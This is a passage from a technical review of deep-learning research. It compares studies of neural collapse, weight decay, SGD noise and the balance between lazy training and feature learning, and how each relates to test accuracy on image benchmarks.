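| AdamW | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

The AdamW network's features collapsed at least as much as those of any other network. Only its last-layer weights failed to align with them, which Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse. The finding that AdamW does not produce neural collapse is therefore correct under the full definition, but it mainly concerns the last layer's weights. This run needed very strong weight decay (λ = 5). At standard settings, AdamW's features were less collapsed too, with an NC1 of 0.20 compared with 0.04 for Adam.

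Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast when they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but their comparison was a weak test of AdamW. The learning rate was 0.0003 and the strongest decay was 0.001, so decoupled decay would take more than three million steps to shrink a weight to 37% of its size. The 90 epochs of training probably took far fewer steps.

### Whether weaker collapse cost accuracy

To see how coupling affects accuracy, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-9 networks on MNIST with optimisers ranging from AdamW to Adam. They kept the total weight decay at 0.0005 and varied how much of it was coupled. Increasing the coupled share smoothly improved s, NC2 and NC3 but hardly changed validation accuracy.

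Almost any convolutional network does well on MNIST, so the experiment left little room for a difference in accuracy to appear. Decoupled decay also does very little at λ = 0.0005. Even at the highest learning rate in Zhao and colleagues' main grid for Adam and AdamW, it would shrink the weights by only about 16% over a whole run. The experiment may therefore have varied the effective strength of decay as well as the coupling.

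On CIFAR-10, the available comparisons slightly favour AdamW. The ResNet-18 that Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi trained was about half a percentage point more accurate with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues' most accurate small vision transformer also used AdamW, with λ = 0.5, and reached 83.7% without data augmentation. Zhao and colleagues describe their transformer runs as preliminary. In these runs, NC3 fell and then rose again as weight decay increased, a less regular relation between decay and collapse than in the convolutional networks.

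None of these comparisons shows that a network lost accuracy because it collapsed less. They don't rule out a benefit from collapse either, because switching between Adam and AdamW changes the whole course of training.

### Better accuracy at the same weight norm

If weight decay improves accuracy by about a point and the final degree of collapse doesn't explain the gain, decay may help by changing how the network trains. D'Angelo and colleagues first tested the traditional explanation, that decay stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-5m, a much larger version of CIFAR-10, with between 10,000 and 5 million images. Every network processed the same total number of images, so it made 500 passes through the smallest subset or one through the largest.

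On the small subsets, networks trained with weight decay still reached zero training error, but their test error was lower than without it. Weight decay also helped slightly in the single-pass runs, where overfitting is hardly possible. In those runs, it seemed to speed up training.

A second experiment shows that small weights are not enough for low test error either. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay λ = 0.01 and learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 epochs, they continued training all the networks at a learning rate of 0.001. The networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same value of the penalised loss that weight decay is supposed to minimise. Their test errors still differed, and were lowest for the networks that had started at a large learning rate.

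D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit to noise. Without decay, a network can keep lowering its cross-entropy by increasing its weights, and the gradients and their noise fade as the loss approaches zero. Decay stops this growth. At a large learning rate, the loss then levels off above zero and the noise persists. They conjecture that the average of the noisy weights behaves as if training minimised

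L + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J‖²

where σ measures the strength of the noise and ‖J‖ is the size of the output's gradient with respect to the weights. On this account, decay matters mainly because it keeps σ from vanishing.

D'Angelo and colleagues tested the conjecture on Tiny-ImageNet with 90 combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. Combinations with the same product ηλ gave similar test errors and similar values of ‖J‖. In batch-normalised networks, this product also sets how fast the weights change direction at equilibrium, so the grid alone can't separate the effect of noise from that of the effective learning rate. But the training loss also levelled off in a VGG without batch normalisation when they combined weight decay with a large learning rate, so at least that part of the mechanism does not require normalisation.

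The role of ‖J‖ is less certain. When D'Angelo and colleagues averaged the weights over many steps, larger learning rates gave smaller values of ‖J‖, as the conjecture predicts. When they instead finished training at a low learning rate, larger initial rates gave larger values. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the noise and therefore the solution that training approaches. Even so, a small ‖J‖ can't be the general reason why networks that start at a large learning rate do better.

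The experiments also provide little evidence about feature learning, because ‖J‖ reflects only the overall size of the tangent kernel and D'Angelo and colleagues did not measure richness. The noise in these experiments may improve accuracy by reshaping the features or in some other way.

### VGG-16 with and without batch normalisation

The largest difference in richness in Nam and colleagues' experiments came from batch normalisation. They trained a VGG-16, a deeper relative of the VGG-11, on CIFAR-100:

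| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 99.5% | 21.7% | 0.66 ± 0.01 |
| With batch normalisation | 100% | 72.0% | 0.073 ± 0.002 |

If the features were all equally strong, these values of D_LR would correspond to about 865 and 116 features for 100 classes. Nam and colleagues conclude that batch normalisation moved the network from the lazy to the rich regime. They present this as a new observation that may help explain why batch normalisation improves accuracy.

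With batch normalisation, the features in the earlier layers became fewer and better aligned with the task from layer to layer. Without it, layers 3 to 6 had similar features, which suggests that the convolutional layers learned very little and that training mostly changed the fully connected layers at the end. Since D_LR does not depend on the starting point, S_init would have been a useful check on whether the unnormalised network was lazy.

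Poor optimisation could explain both the low accuracy and the high D_LR. Nam and colleagues list one set of training settings for both networks: SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.00001 and 400 epochs. They report no separate tuning. Batch normalisation changes which learning rates work well, so a learning rate that suits one network may work poorly for the other.

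The unnormalised network reached 99.5% training accuracy, so this objection can't be that it failed to fit its data. Its learning rate may still have been badly chosen. In Nam and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, a bad learning rate made the ResNet-18 12 points worse even though it fit its training data perfectly. The gap here is 50 points, so the learning rate would have to matter far more for the VGG-16, but it could, because deep networks are much harder to train without normalisation.

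The initial weights are another possible cause. In a ReLU network with 16 layers and no normalisation or biases, making every initial weight 10% larger multiplies the output by 1.1¹⁶, or about 4.6, and reduces γ by the same factor. Small changes to the initialisation can therefore affect whether such a network is lazy. Batch normalisation removes this sensitivity for all the weights that feed normalised layers. Nam and colleagues made the targets ten times larger than usual, which is equivalent to γ = 10 and should have favoured feature learning. The unnormalised network still looked lazy, so a problem in the early layers is a more likely cause than a badly chosen output scale.

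A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate and initial weights separately for each network, then compare D_LR at the best settings. If the gap in D_LR remained, batch normalisation would affect feature learning beyond making the network easier to train. If the gap disappeared, batch normalisation would still be useful in practice, because it allows rich training over a wider range of settings.

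Some theory supports a more direct effect. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse* (Pan and Cao, 2023) proves that neural collapse emerges in a simplified model when the last-layer features are batch-normalised and training uses weight decay. Normalisation fixes the overall size of the features and decay limits the size of the last layer's weights, so the network can't keep lowering its loss just by making either larger. To get close to the lowest possible loss, it has to arrange the classes symmetrically. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that the result describes solutions that are already close to optimal and does not establish whether a given optimiser will reach one.

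The theorem does not directly cover the VGG-16 either. Its last hidden layers are fully connected and have no batch normalisation, so nothing fixes the size of the features that D_LR measures. Batch normalisation can affect those features only through the convolutional layers before them.

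## Experiments that set feature-learning strength directly

Batch normalisation changed both the VGG-16's features and how easily it trained, so that comparison can't show which of the two raised its accuracy. Dividing the output by γ is a cleaner test because it moves the network between lazy training and feature learning without changing the data, the architecture or the set of functions the network can represent.

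The main side effect of changing γ is that the range of usable learning rates shifts. Researchers deal with this by trying many learning rates at each γ and comparing the best results, or by taking steps so small that the learning rate no longer matters. Most also compare only networks that have fitted their training data, which Chizat and colleagues' lazy VGG-11 had not done.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

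Geiger and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 images from standard datasets and randomly divided the classes into two groups. Training stopped once the network had classified every training image correctly by a set margin. In most runs, each step was tiny and used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise.

| Network | Images | Training method | Better regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Feature learning |
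| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | Unclear |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Adam or tiny steps | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, handwritten letters | Tiny steps | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, compressed to ten numbers per image | Tiny steps | Feature learning, slightly |

The convolutional network's results on Fashion-MNIST were unclear, but it did best in a narrow range of intermediate γ, which is an early hint of an optimum.

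Two further results strengthen the evidence from fully connected networks. Geiger and colleagues averaged the outputs of up to 20 networks with different initial weights, which removes most of the error due to random initialisation, and the lazy networks still did better on Fashion-MNIST. They also used the tangent kernel of a trained network for kernel learning from scratch, and the test error was essentially the same as the network's own. So when feature learning did worse than lazy training, it had replaced the network's random initial kernel with one that generalised less well.

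For convolutional networks, the advantage of feature learning may grow with the amount of data. Geiger and colleagues cite a related experiment on MNIST in which feature learning gave a lower test error than lazy training at every training-set size. With n training images, the error fell as n^(−1/2) for feature learning and n^(−1/3) for lazy training. At these rates, ten times as many images would divide the error by 3.2 with feature learning and by 2.2 with lazy training.

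### How sparse features can hurt

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, confirmed that very wide fully connected networks do better in the lazy regime on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They proposed an explanation based on how many different neurons a network ends up using.

Feature learning tends to make many neurons compute the same thing, as in the condensation that Xu and colleagues observed. Petrini and colleagues argue that a network with one hidden layer then behaves as if it had at most about as many neurons as training examples, however wide it is. Each ReLU neuron adds a crease to the network's function at the inputs where it switches on. A function built from a few distinct neurons has a few pronounced creases, while a lazy network combines many random neurons into a smoother function. Creases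 are useful if the correct output changes sharply, but they cause errors in directions where it should hardly change.

To calculate the cost, Petrini and colleagues placed the inputs on a sphere in d dimensions and drew the target function at random, with a chosen smoothness. The test error falls as n^(−β), and for very smooth targets the exponents are

- lazy training: β = 2d/(d − 1)
- feature learning: β = (d + 2)/(d − 1)

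| Dimension d | β, lazy | β, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Very large | 2 | 1 |

In five dimensions, ten times as many examples would divide the error by 316 in the lazy regime and by 56 with feature learning. If the target is rough enough, the error falls at the same rate in both regimes. The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations agreed with it. It assumes a very small penalty on the weights, which for this network is equivalent to weight decay. Weight decay could therefore in principle lower accuracy by promoting feature learning. Small initial weights produced the same sparsity without a penalty.

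For photographs, the directions in which the output should hardly change include small smooth distortions. If every pixel of a cat picture moves by about one position, it is still a picture of a cat. Petrini and colleagues measured

R = average ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / average ‖f(x + ε) − f(x)‖²

where τ distorts the image slightly and ε is random noise that changes the pixels by the same amount overall. A low R means that the network tolerates distortions better than noise. On all three image datasets, R was lower for the lazy networks.

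This is a correlation, and a network that generalises badly for some other reason could also be too sensitive to distortions. Feature learning had a known benefit here, since the networks learned to ignore uninformative pixels near the edges of the images. This could easily have made them more accurate than the lazy networks, but they were less accurate, which supports the theory on this point.

Petrini and colleagues point out that the best architectures often lack tolerance of distortions at initialisation and acquire it during training, so built-in tolerance does not seem to explain why convolutional networks escape the problem. Feature learning seems to make convolutional networks smoother along distortions and fully connected networks rougher, and they leave open why.

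### Adding noise

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, varied γ together with the ratio η/B, where B is the batch size. When batches are small, this ratio sets the strength of SGD noise. They trained a fully connected network to distinguish even digits from odd, and a convolutional network to distinguish the animals in CIFAR-10 from everything else. The main comparison used 1,024 training images.

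The loss in these experiments is exactly zero once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. Training continued until the loss reached zero, so all the networks fitted their training data equally well and had as much time as they needed. The loss is also flat around every zero-loss solution, so differences in final sharpness can't explain differences in test error.

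Both networks had their lowest test error with strong feature learning and a well-chosen noise level. The best noise level was a roughly constant fraction of the highest one at which training was stable. That limit changes with γ, and after conversion to the usual loss it follows the same γ^(2/L) law as in the shared-weight chain. An experimenter who kept η/B fixed while raising γ would move away from the best noise level and might wrongly blame feature learning for the drop in accuracy.

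In the lazy regime, the effect of noise depended on the network and on the amount of data:

- In the fully connected network, a little noise raised the test error slightly, but noise just below the stability limit lowered it.
- In the convolutional network with 1,024 images, noise raised the test error all the way up to the limit.
- With more images, noise first hurt the convolutional network and then helped it.

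Adding noise and raising γ both take a network out of the lazy regime, but in the convolutional network with 1,024 images, raising γ improved accuracy while adding noise reduced it. How far the weights move is therefore not enough to predict accuracy, even within one architecture and dataset.

Sclocchi and colleagues attribute the extra movement to the images closest to the boundary between the classes, which are the hardest to fit. Noise enlarges the weights in directions irrelevant to the task, so the network has to enlarge its useful weights as well to fit these images. Training therefore takes longer and the weights move further. In a linear classifier, where the useful and useless weights are easy to separate, the useless weights grew in proportion to η/B. More noise only makes both larger, while fitting more training data requires a higher ratio of useful to useless weights.

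In the lazy regime, the total weight change grew almost in proportion to the noise level η/B and roughly as √n. Test error began to improve at about the noise level where this change became as large as the initial weights, which is where the network stopped being lazy. That noise level fell roughly as 1/√n. If the trend continued, it would be seven times lower for the full 50,000 CIFAR-10 images than for 1,024. A learning rate and batch size that keep a network lazy on a small subset could therefore produce feature learning on the full dataset at the same γ.

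Researchers do not yet know what determines whether noise helps or hurts. Sclocchi and colleagues single out the rise and fall of test error in lazy convolutional networks as an open problem.

### Training on fresh images

Atanasov and colleagues varied γ in online training, rather than reusing a fixed training set as all the experiments so far did. They mostly used CIFAR-5M and a generated set of a million digits, and swept the learning rate separately for each γ.

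In a convolutional network on CIFAR-5M, test accuracy rose with γ and then levelled off, and networks with γ far above 1 matched or beat those with γ = 1. When the runs were too short, accuracy dipped at the largest values of γ, but the dip went away with longer training. The same happened in other architectures.

The dip occurs because, at large γ, the loss stays almost flat at first and then drops suddenly. The number of steps before the drop is proportional to γ/η, where η is the learning rate. Since the best learning rate grows only as γ^(2/L) in a network with L layers, the delay grows as γ^(1−2/L). For four layers this is √γ, so raising γ from 1 to 10,000 makes the delay 100 times as long.

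Atanasov and colleagues found that the last-layer features lined up with the labels during this plateau, before the loss dropped, an effect known as silent alignment. A network stopped on the plateau would therefore have improved features but an accuracy close to chance. The delay is partly due to SGD, since a simple model trained with sign descent, a special case of Adam, leaves the plateau almost immediately.

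After the drop, networks with different large values of γ reached similar losses, gave similar outputs on held-out images, and had last-layer features that matched the labels about equally well. This suggests that accuracy levels off because, above a certain value, γ mainly changes how long the network takes to learn and has little effect on what it learns.

Networks with γ below about 0.001 behaved almost identically throughout training, as expected of lazy networks. Their weight updates were so small that single-precision arithmetic could round them away, so Atanasov and colleagues had to switch to double precision. An experimenter who used single precision could mistake rounding errors for a weakness of lazy training.

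The TinyImageNet runs were not strictly online, because their fresh examples were random crops and rotations of the same pictures, which are less varied than new photographs. The runs on CIFAR-5M and the generated digits don't have this limitation.

### An optimal strength

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, used ordinary repeated training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for a VGG-19 with batch normalisation and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. They multiplied the output by a constant c, so γ = 1/c, and divided the learning rate by c. At each c, they tried a range of learning rates with three runs per setting, and kept only settings in which all three runs exceeded 99% training accuracy.

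Test accuracy peaked at an intermediate γ in all four networks. In one of them, the best CIFAR-100 accuracy across all the learning rates tried was 53.57% with the usual output scale (γ = 1) and 59.76% with γ = 16. Tuning the learning rate alone would therefore not have produced the six-point gain.

Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-100; the ResNet-18 in Nam and colleagues' learning-rate sweep reached 78.3%. Yeom and colleagues deliberately left out data augmentation, weight decay, momentum and learning-rate schedules, and trained for 80 epochs. Their experiment therefore shows that γ matters in this simple setup, where accuracy has a lot of room to improve, but the gain could be much smaller in a well-tuned network. Augmentation acts somewhat like extra data, which may shift the best γ. Weight decay keeps changing the features after the network has fitted its data, so the starting value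 of γ might matter less.

Each accuracy is also the highest that the network reached on the test images at any epoch, which somewhat inflates the results for every setting. Yeom and colleagues ran a check with a ResNet-18 on artificial images, choosing the stopping point on separate validation images, and the best γ stayed the same.

The artificial images were pictures of ten dog breeds made by an image generator. Yeom and colleagues controlled how varied the pictures were by restricting the generator's random input to 32, 64 or 128 dimensions. The more varied the pictures were, the more accuracy the ResNet-18 lost when γ was far from its best value.

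### Over-alignment and over-fitting

Yeom and colleagues explain the optimum with a two-layer ReLU network that has to separate two clouds of points in d dimensions. The clouds are centred at κs and −κs, where s is a direction of length 1, and each coordinate has noise of standard deviation σ. The ideal classifier looks only at the position along s. The network doesn't know s, but it can estimate it from the average of the training examples in a class. For n examples per class, the angle φ between this average and s is given approximately by

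tan φ = (σ/κ) √(d/n)

One of the paper's simulations used 50 training examples, 25 per class, in 128 dimensions, with κ = 1.5 and σ = 1. These values make φ about 56 degrees, so the class average is a poor estimate of the true class mean. With 2,500 examples per class, φ would be about 9 degrees.

Training has two phases when γ is large. In the first, the network's output is too small to affect the loss much, and the neurons turn towards the class averages. In the second, the output grows and the loss falls, but the neurons' directions hardly change. A larger γ makes the first phase longer, so the neurons end up closer to the class averages and the network's final direction lies in a narrower cone around the class average.

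This splits the test error above the ideal into two parts:

- **Over-alignment** is the error that even the best direction in the cone would make. If the cone is narrow and the class average is wrong, the true direction s lies outside it.
- **Over-fitting** is the additional error because training doesn't find the best direction in the cone. It tends to be larger when the cone is wide.

Over-alignment grows with γ and over-fitting shrinks, so their sum can have a minimum in between. The simulation showed such a minimum.

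The balance depends on the amount of data. As the training set size n increases, the class average approaches s, and a narrow cone around it does no harm. With unlimited data, the best choice in this model is the largest possible γ. Yeom and colleagues estimate from their error bound that the best γ grows as n² and, measured relative to the usual output scale, in proportion to the width. In five-layer convolutional networks trained on the artificial dogs, the measured optimum roughly followed both trends. If the n² trend held generally, doubling the training set would quadruple the best γ.

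The agreement is encouraging, but the model is very different from a ResNet. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. It also requires any two training examples to point in broadly similar directions if they share a class and in broadly opposite directions if they don't, which isn't true of real images. A single direction is enough to solve the task, so the model leaves out the layered features that make convolutional networks useful.

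### Reconciling the results

The four studies that swept γ differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Training images | Training stops | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | 10,000, reused | When every image fits with a margin | Small for fully connected networks, large for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 |
| Sclocchi and colleagues | 1,024 in the main comparison, reused | When the loss is exactly zero | Large, with tuned noise |
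| Atanasov and colleagues | Mostly fresh | After a fixed number of steps | Large, with little change beyond some point |
| Yeom and colleagues | 50,000 for CIFAR, reused | After 80 epochs, scored at the best epoch | Intermediate |

The last two studies disagree partly because they define γ differently. Yeom and colleagues use γ = 1/c, whereas Atanasov and colleagues use γ = 1/(c√N), where N is the number of last-layer features. A value of γ = 16 in Yeom and colleagues' units is therefore about 0.7 in Atanasov and colleagues' units for a ResNet-18, which has 512 last-layer features, and about 0.35 for a ResNet-50, which has 2,048. The conversion is approximate because the two studies also scale the hidden layers differently, but the optimum that Yeom and colleagues found seems to be close to γ = 1 in Atanasov and colleagues' units. In both studies, accuracy improves as γ rises to about this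 level. Above it, accuracy falls in the study with repeated data and levels off in the one with fresh data.

Training time does not explain this difference. In online training, accuracy dips at large γ if training is too short. But in the offline experiments, Yeom and colleagues compared only networks that had almost completely fitted their data, and report that further training made test performance worse.

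Data reuse is a better explanation. A network that sees the same images repeatedly can adapt its features to accidents of that sample, and stronger feature learning lets it adapt further. In online training, the network has no fixed sample to adapt to. The over-alignment model is consistent with this explanation, since its optimal γ keeps increasing as data become plentiful. Noise also seems to matter less online. Atanasov and colleagues found that batch size hardly changed the average loss curve, whereas Sclocchi and colleagues found that noise acted mainly late in training, when the network was fitting the last few images.

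Architecture explains why lazy training can outperform feature learning. It does so most clearly in fully connected networks on images, where Petrini and colleagues' account of creases and distortions is plausible. But that account can't easily explain why Yeom and colleagues' ResNets lost accuracy at large γ, because feature learning usually makes convolutional networks more tolerant of distortions.

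The two theories also lead to different predictions about larger training sets. For smooth targets, Petrini and colleagues predict that the advantage of lazy training grows with the size of the training set, while Yeom and colleagues predict that strong feature learning eventually performs better. They study different tasks, so both could be right, but it is unclear which task is more like recognising photographs.

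The results for fully connected networks on MNIST conflict more directly. Geiger and colleagues found that lazy training worked better, while Sclocchi and colleagues got their lowest error with feature learning. Tuned noise may explain the difference, since Geiger and colleagues used none on MNIST. However, their fully connected network on CIFAR-10 also did better in the lazy regime when they trained it with Adam in batches of 32, which adds noise. The two studies also differed in the number of images, depth, activation function and how they grouped the digits, any of which could matter.

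None of the four sweeps varied only data reuse. D'Angelo and colleagues did this for weight decay, using subsets of CIFAR-5m. A sweep over γ with that design would show directly whether the drop in accuracy at large γ comes from repeating the data.

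## Cases where feature learning and test accuracy come apart

A network that learns features strongly may adapt them to patterns that hold only in its training images. In photographs nobody knows those patterns beforehand, so Nam and colleagues planted one. They wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of all 60,000 MNIST training images, switching on one pixel for each digit. In the test images, they used the same pixels to encode a random digit. They then trained a four-layer fully connected network in two ways:

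| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR (lower = richer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers trained | 100% | 10.0% | 0.0087 |
| Only the last layer trained | 98.7% | 74.4% | 0.63 |

A random code matches the true digit one time in ten, so a network that always predicted the digit indicated by the code would score 10.0%. The last-layer features fit this explanation, since the fully trained network used only ten of them, and those ten were irrelevant to the true digits in the test images. The network with frozen layers couldn't specialise in this way, because each of its random features mixes hundreds of pixels and the code has little influence on any one feature.

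The fully trained network had learned a rule that worked very well on its training data. If the test images had carried correct codes, it would presumably have scored close to 100%, higher than the lazy network. The experiment therefore tests the network on data that break a rule which held throughout training, whereas most of the accuracies in earlier experiments come from test images of the same kind as the training images. But it shows that a network can be almost perfectly rich by D_LR while its features are useless for the intended task.

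Lazy training can still do well on an easy task without a planted code. On ordinary MNIST, a convolutional network reached 99.1% accuracy when all layers were trained, which made it rich, and 96.8% when only the last layer was trained, which made it lazy. The lazy network misclassified about 3.6 times as many images, although Nam and colleagues call the two performances similar.

### Shuffled labels

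A more common way to separate feature learning from generalisation is to shuffle the training labels, so that the network has to memorise them. Nam and colleagues did this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Labels shuffled | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | D_LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.0% | 0.031 ± 0.004 |
| 10% | 100% | 66.1% | 0.042 ± 0.003 |
| All | 100% | 9.5% | 0.034 ± 0.004 |

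Test accuracy fell by 85 points, but D_LR hardly moved. If all features were equally strong, each of these networks would have about 11 features for ten classes. The network trained on pure noise was as rich as the one trained on correct labels, to within the spread between runs. (Nam and colleagues list a training set of 10,000 images for these runs, though 95.0% looks more like a result from all 50,000.)

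Nam and colleagues also calculated how well the strongest features could express the true class labels. In networks trained on correct labels, the top ten features expressed them well. In networks trained on shuffled labels, the top ten still accounted for the network's outputs, but those outputs had little to do with the true classes. Nam and colleagues suggest that neural collapse, too, may be a sign of rich training rather than of generalisation.

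### Strength and quality

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, make a general argument out of results like these. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, which is how much the features change, from its quality, which is how much the change improves predictions. They measure quality by the gap

gap(n) = test error of the initial tangent kernel − test error of the trained network

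where both learn from the same n examples. A large gap means that the network found useful features that it did not have at the start.

How much a network outperforms its kernel depends heavily on the task. Göring and colleagues used "staircase" functions, such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, in which every z is 1 or −1 and each term adds at least one new input. Only eight of the 30 inputs mattered. Beyond roughly 1,000 training examples, a fully connected network's error was orders of magnitude lower than its kernel's. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet and its kernel performed about equally well with up to roughly 10,000 training images. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to the initial kernel, which suits natural images but is badly matched to staircase functions.

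To test whether the strength of feature learning tracks its quality, Göring and colleagues compared networks trained on true and shuffled labels. They measured strength as one minus the CKA between the tangent kernels before and after training. On CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish the two kinds of network. On the staircase task, the kernel changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones from about 3,000 examples onwards. But when they divided the network's output by γ = 0.01, the difference in kernel change disappeared, while the test error stayed about the same. They conclude that kernel change does not reliably predict generalisation.

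It is less clear that feature learning had become unimportant. A value of γ = 0.01 should push a network towards lazy training, and a lazy network would have had the much higher error of its kernel. Since the error did not rise, the network was probably still learning features. Göring and colleagues list the same optimiser and learning rate for both values of γ (AdamW at 0.005), and that rate may have been far too high for lazy training at γ = 0.01. The rescaling therefore shows that this measure of kernel change can lose its signal, which is a problem for the measure. It doesn't show that a network can solve the task without changing its features. (One sentence in the paper could be read as saying that the error curves for true and shuffled labels merged as well, but the figure's caption says that the error did not change.)

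Two other measures had mixed results. Göring and colleagues counted how many last-layer features were needed to express 95% of the network's output, and found no difference between true and shuffled labels on either task. They also measured how much of a layer each input has to itself. In the first layer of a network trained on 20,000 staircase examples, a few inputs had high values and the rest were close to zero. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels or with only 100 examples. However, the measure is sensitive to γ, and researchers can recognise the right pattern only if they know which inputs matter.

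Göring and colleagues also counted the features needed to express the true target function instead of the network's output, and this count did follow the test error closely. It is a reasonable definition of feature quality, but computing it requires the correct answers, which are already enough to measure the test error directly.

### What shuffled labels can rule out

Every network trained on fully shuffled CIFAR-10 labels scores about 10% on the test set, whatever its learning rate, weight decay or other training settings. The drop from 95% with true labels comes from the shuffling. A measure that gives the same value for true and shuffled labels therefore can't predict accuracy in every case, but it could still rank the accuracy of networks trained on the same images and labels.

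Göring and colleagues set the stricter test for a good reason. They want a theory of why networks generalise, and such a theory has to include the data because the same architecture can fit both real and random labels. Feature-learning strength alone is therefore not enough to explain generalisation. Choosing a learning rate for CIFAR-10 is an easier problem because the data are already fixed.

The staircase results offer some support for the more limited kind of prediction, because the strength and quality of feature learning rose together when only the amount of data varied. With true labels and γ = 1, the kernel began to change more at around 3,000 examples, not far above the point at which the network began to outperform its kernel.

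### Collapse on training and test images

The amount of data can also make feature learning and accuracy diverge. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) trained several standard architectures on five image datasets until the models made no training errors. They then measured within-class collapse using a ratio similar to NC1. The ratio usually became very small on training images, but never on test images.

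Hui and colleagues increased a ResNet-18's CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, stopping each run at the same training loss. With more images, the training features collapsed less, but the test features clustered more tightly. More training data also improves accuracy, so the more accurate networks had less collapsed training features. They caution that the trend in training features depends on when training stops, since they would expect full collapse at every training set size given unlimited time.

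Nam and colleagues report what looks like the opposite trend. In their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both D_LR and test error began to fall faster once the training set exceeded about 1,000 images. Training time may explain the disagreement, because the networks with more data also had many more steps in which to collapse. They list 200 epochs for these runs, which is about 1,600 steps for 1,000 images and 78,000 steps for 50,000 images.

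Hui and colleagues point out that good accuracy doesn't require collapse. Networks that see each example at most once never fit a fixed training set, so they don't collapse, yet they can match the accuracy of networks that do. Extra layers can also add collapse to any trained classifier without changing its predictions. These layers turn the classifier's decision into a list with a one for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. If that list serves as the new last-layer features, those features take only ten values on CIFAR-10, for both training and test images. If the decisions are balanced across classes, D_LR would drop to zero while accuracy stayed the same.

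### Features for a different task

Collapse discards differences within a class, which may matter for a later task. Hui and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a network learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, and its features collapse completely on test images as well. Every image then maps to one of two points. A classifier that uses those features to recognise the original ten classes can predict only two of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%.

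Real networks do not collapse this far on test images, so Hui and colleagues also tested the idea with ordinary training. They trained a ResNet-18 to separate four kinds of object from four kinds of animal and saved copies during training. They then gave each copy a new last layer and trained all its weights to classify all eight classes, using 10,000 other images and a range of learning rates. Copies that had collapsed more on the first task reached lower accuracy on the second. A fully connected network that first learned to separate odd and even MNIST digits showed the same pattern.

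The more collapsed copies had usually trained for longer, which also changes other things, such as the size of the weights. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of collapse. Its result is still consistent with Chou and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 features transferred worse to CIFAR-100 at large γ.

Whether rich features help on a second task depends on how the two tasks are related. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, calculate this relationship for a linear network in which each input has its own weights in two successive layers, much like the two-weight network. After the first task, they keep the first layer, reset the second and train on the new task. Many solutions fit the new training data, and training reaches the one with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for using an input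 depends on how heavily the network used that input in the first task.

Their formula gives these costs for a network with a small overall initial scale of 0.001 and a second layer reset to zero. The "used" input had a coefficient of 3.2 after the first task:

| Initial layers | Cost of coefficient 1 on a used input | Cost of coefficient 1 on an unused input | Effect of doubling the coefficient on a used input |
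|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.078 | 2.95 | Cost × 3.9 |
| Second layer 14 times larger | 1.6 | 5.3 | Cost × 2.4 |

With equal layers, the penalty for using a new input is 38 times that for an old one, so the network strongly tends to reuse old inputs. Because doubling a coefficient nearly quadruples its penalty, the network also spreads its coefficients over many old inputs, as a lazy network does. With a larger second layer, the network is more likely to pick out a few inputs, which is the richer behaviour in this model, but the penalty for a new input is only about three times that for an old one. Anguita and colleagues prove that no initialisation gives both the strongest possible reuse and the strongest tendency to pick out a few inputs.

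Making the first layer relatively smaller increased the error when the new task depended on all the inputs used in the first task, but reduced it when the new task depended on only a tenth of them. Two networks that do equally well on the first task can therefore differ on the new one, and which does better depends on what the new task is.

Anguita and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 98 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then on the remaining two, using 50 random splits. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers generally improved accuracy on the new classes, as their theory suggests. But in a batch-normalised network, smaller weights also raise the effective learning rate, which may have contributed to the improvement. They acknowledge that their theory leaves out normalisation and that they did not control how many features the old and new classes shared.

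### The same D_LR with very different accuracy

Comparing D_LR across tasks shows how little a single value reveals about accuracy. All these networks come from Nam and colleagues:

| Network and task | D_LR | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, division modulo 97, before grokking | 0.51 | 5.2% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 55.4% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST, last layer only | 0.51 | 96.8% |
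| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, shuffled labels | 0.034 | 9.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.025 | 78.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, correct labels | 0.031 | 95.0% |

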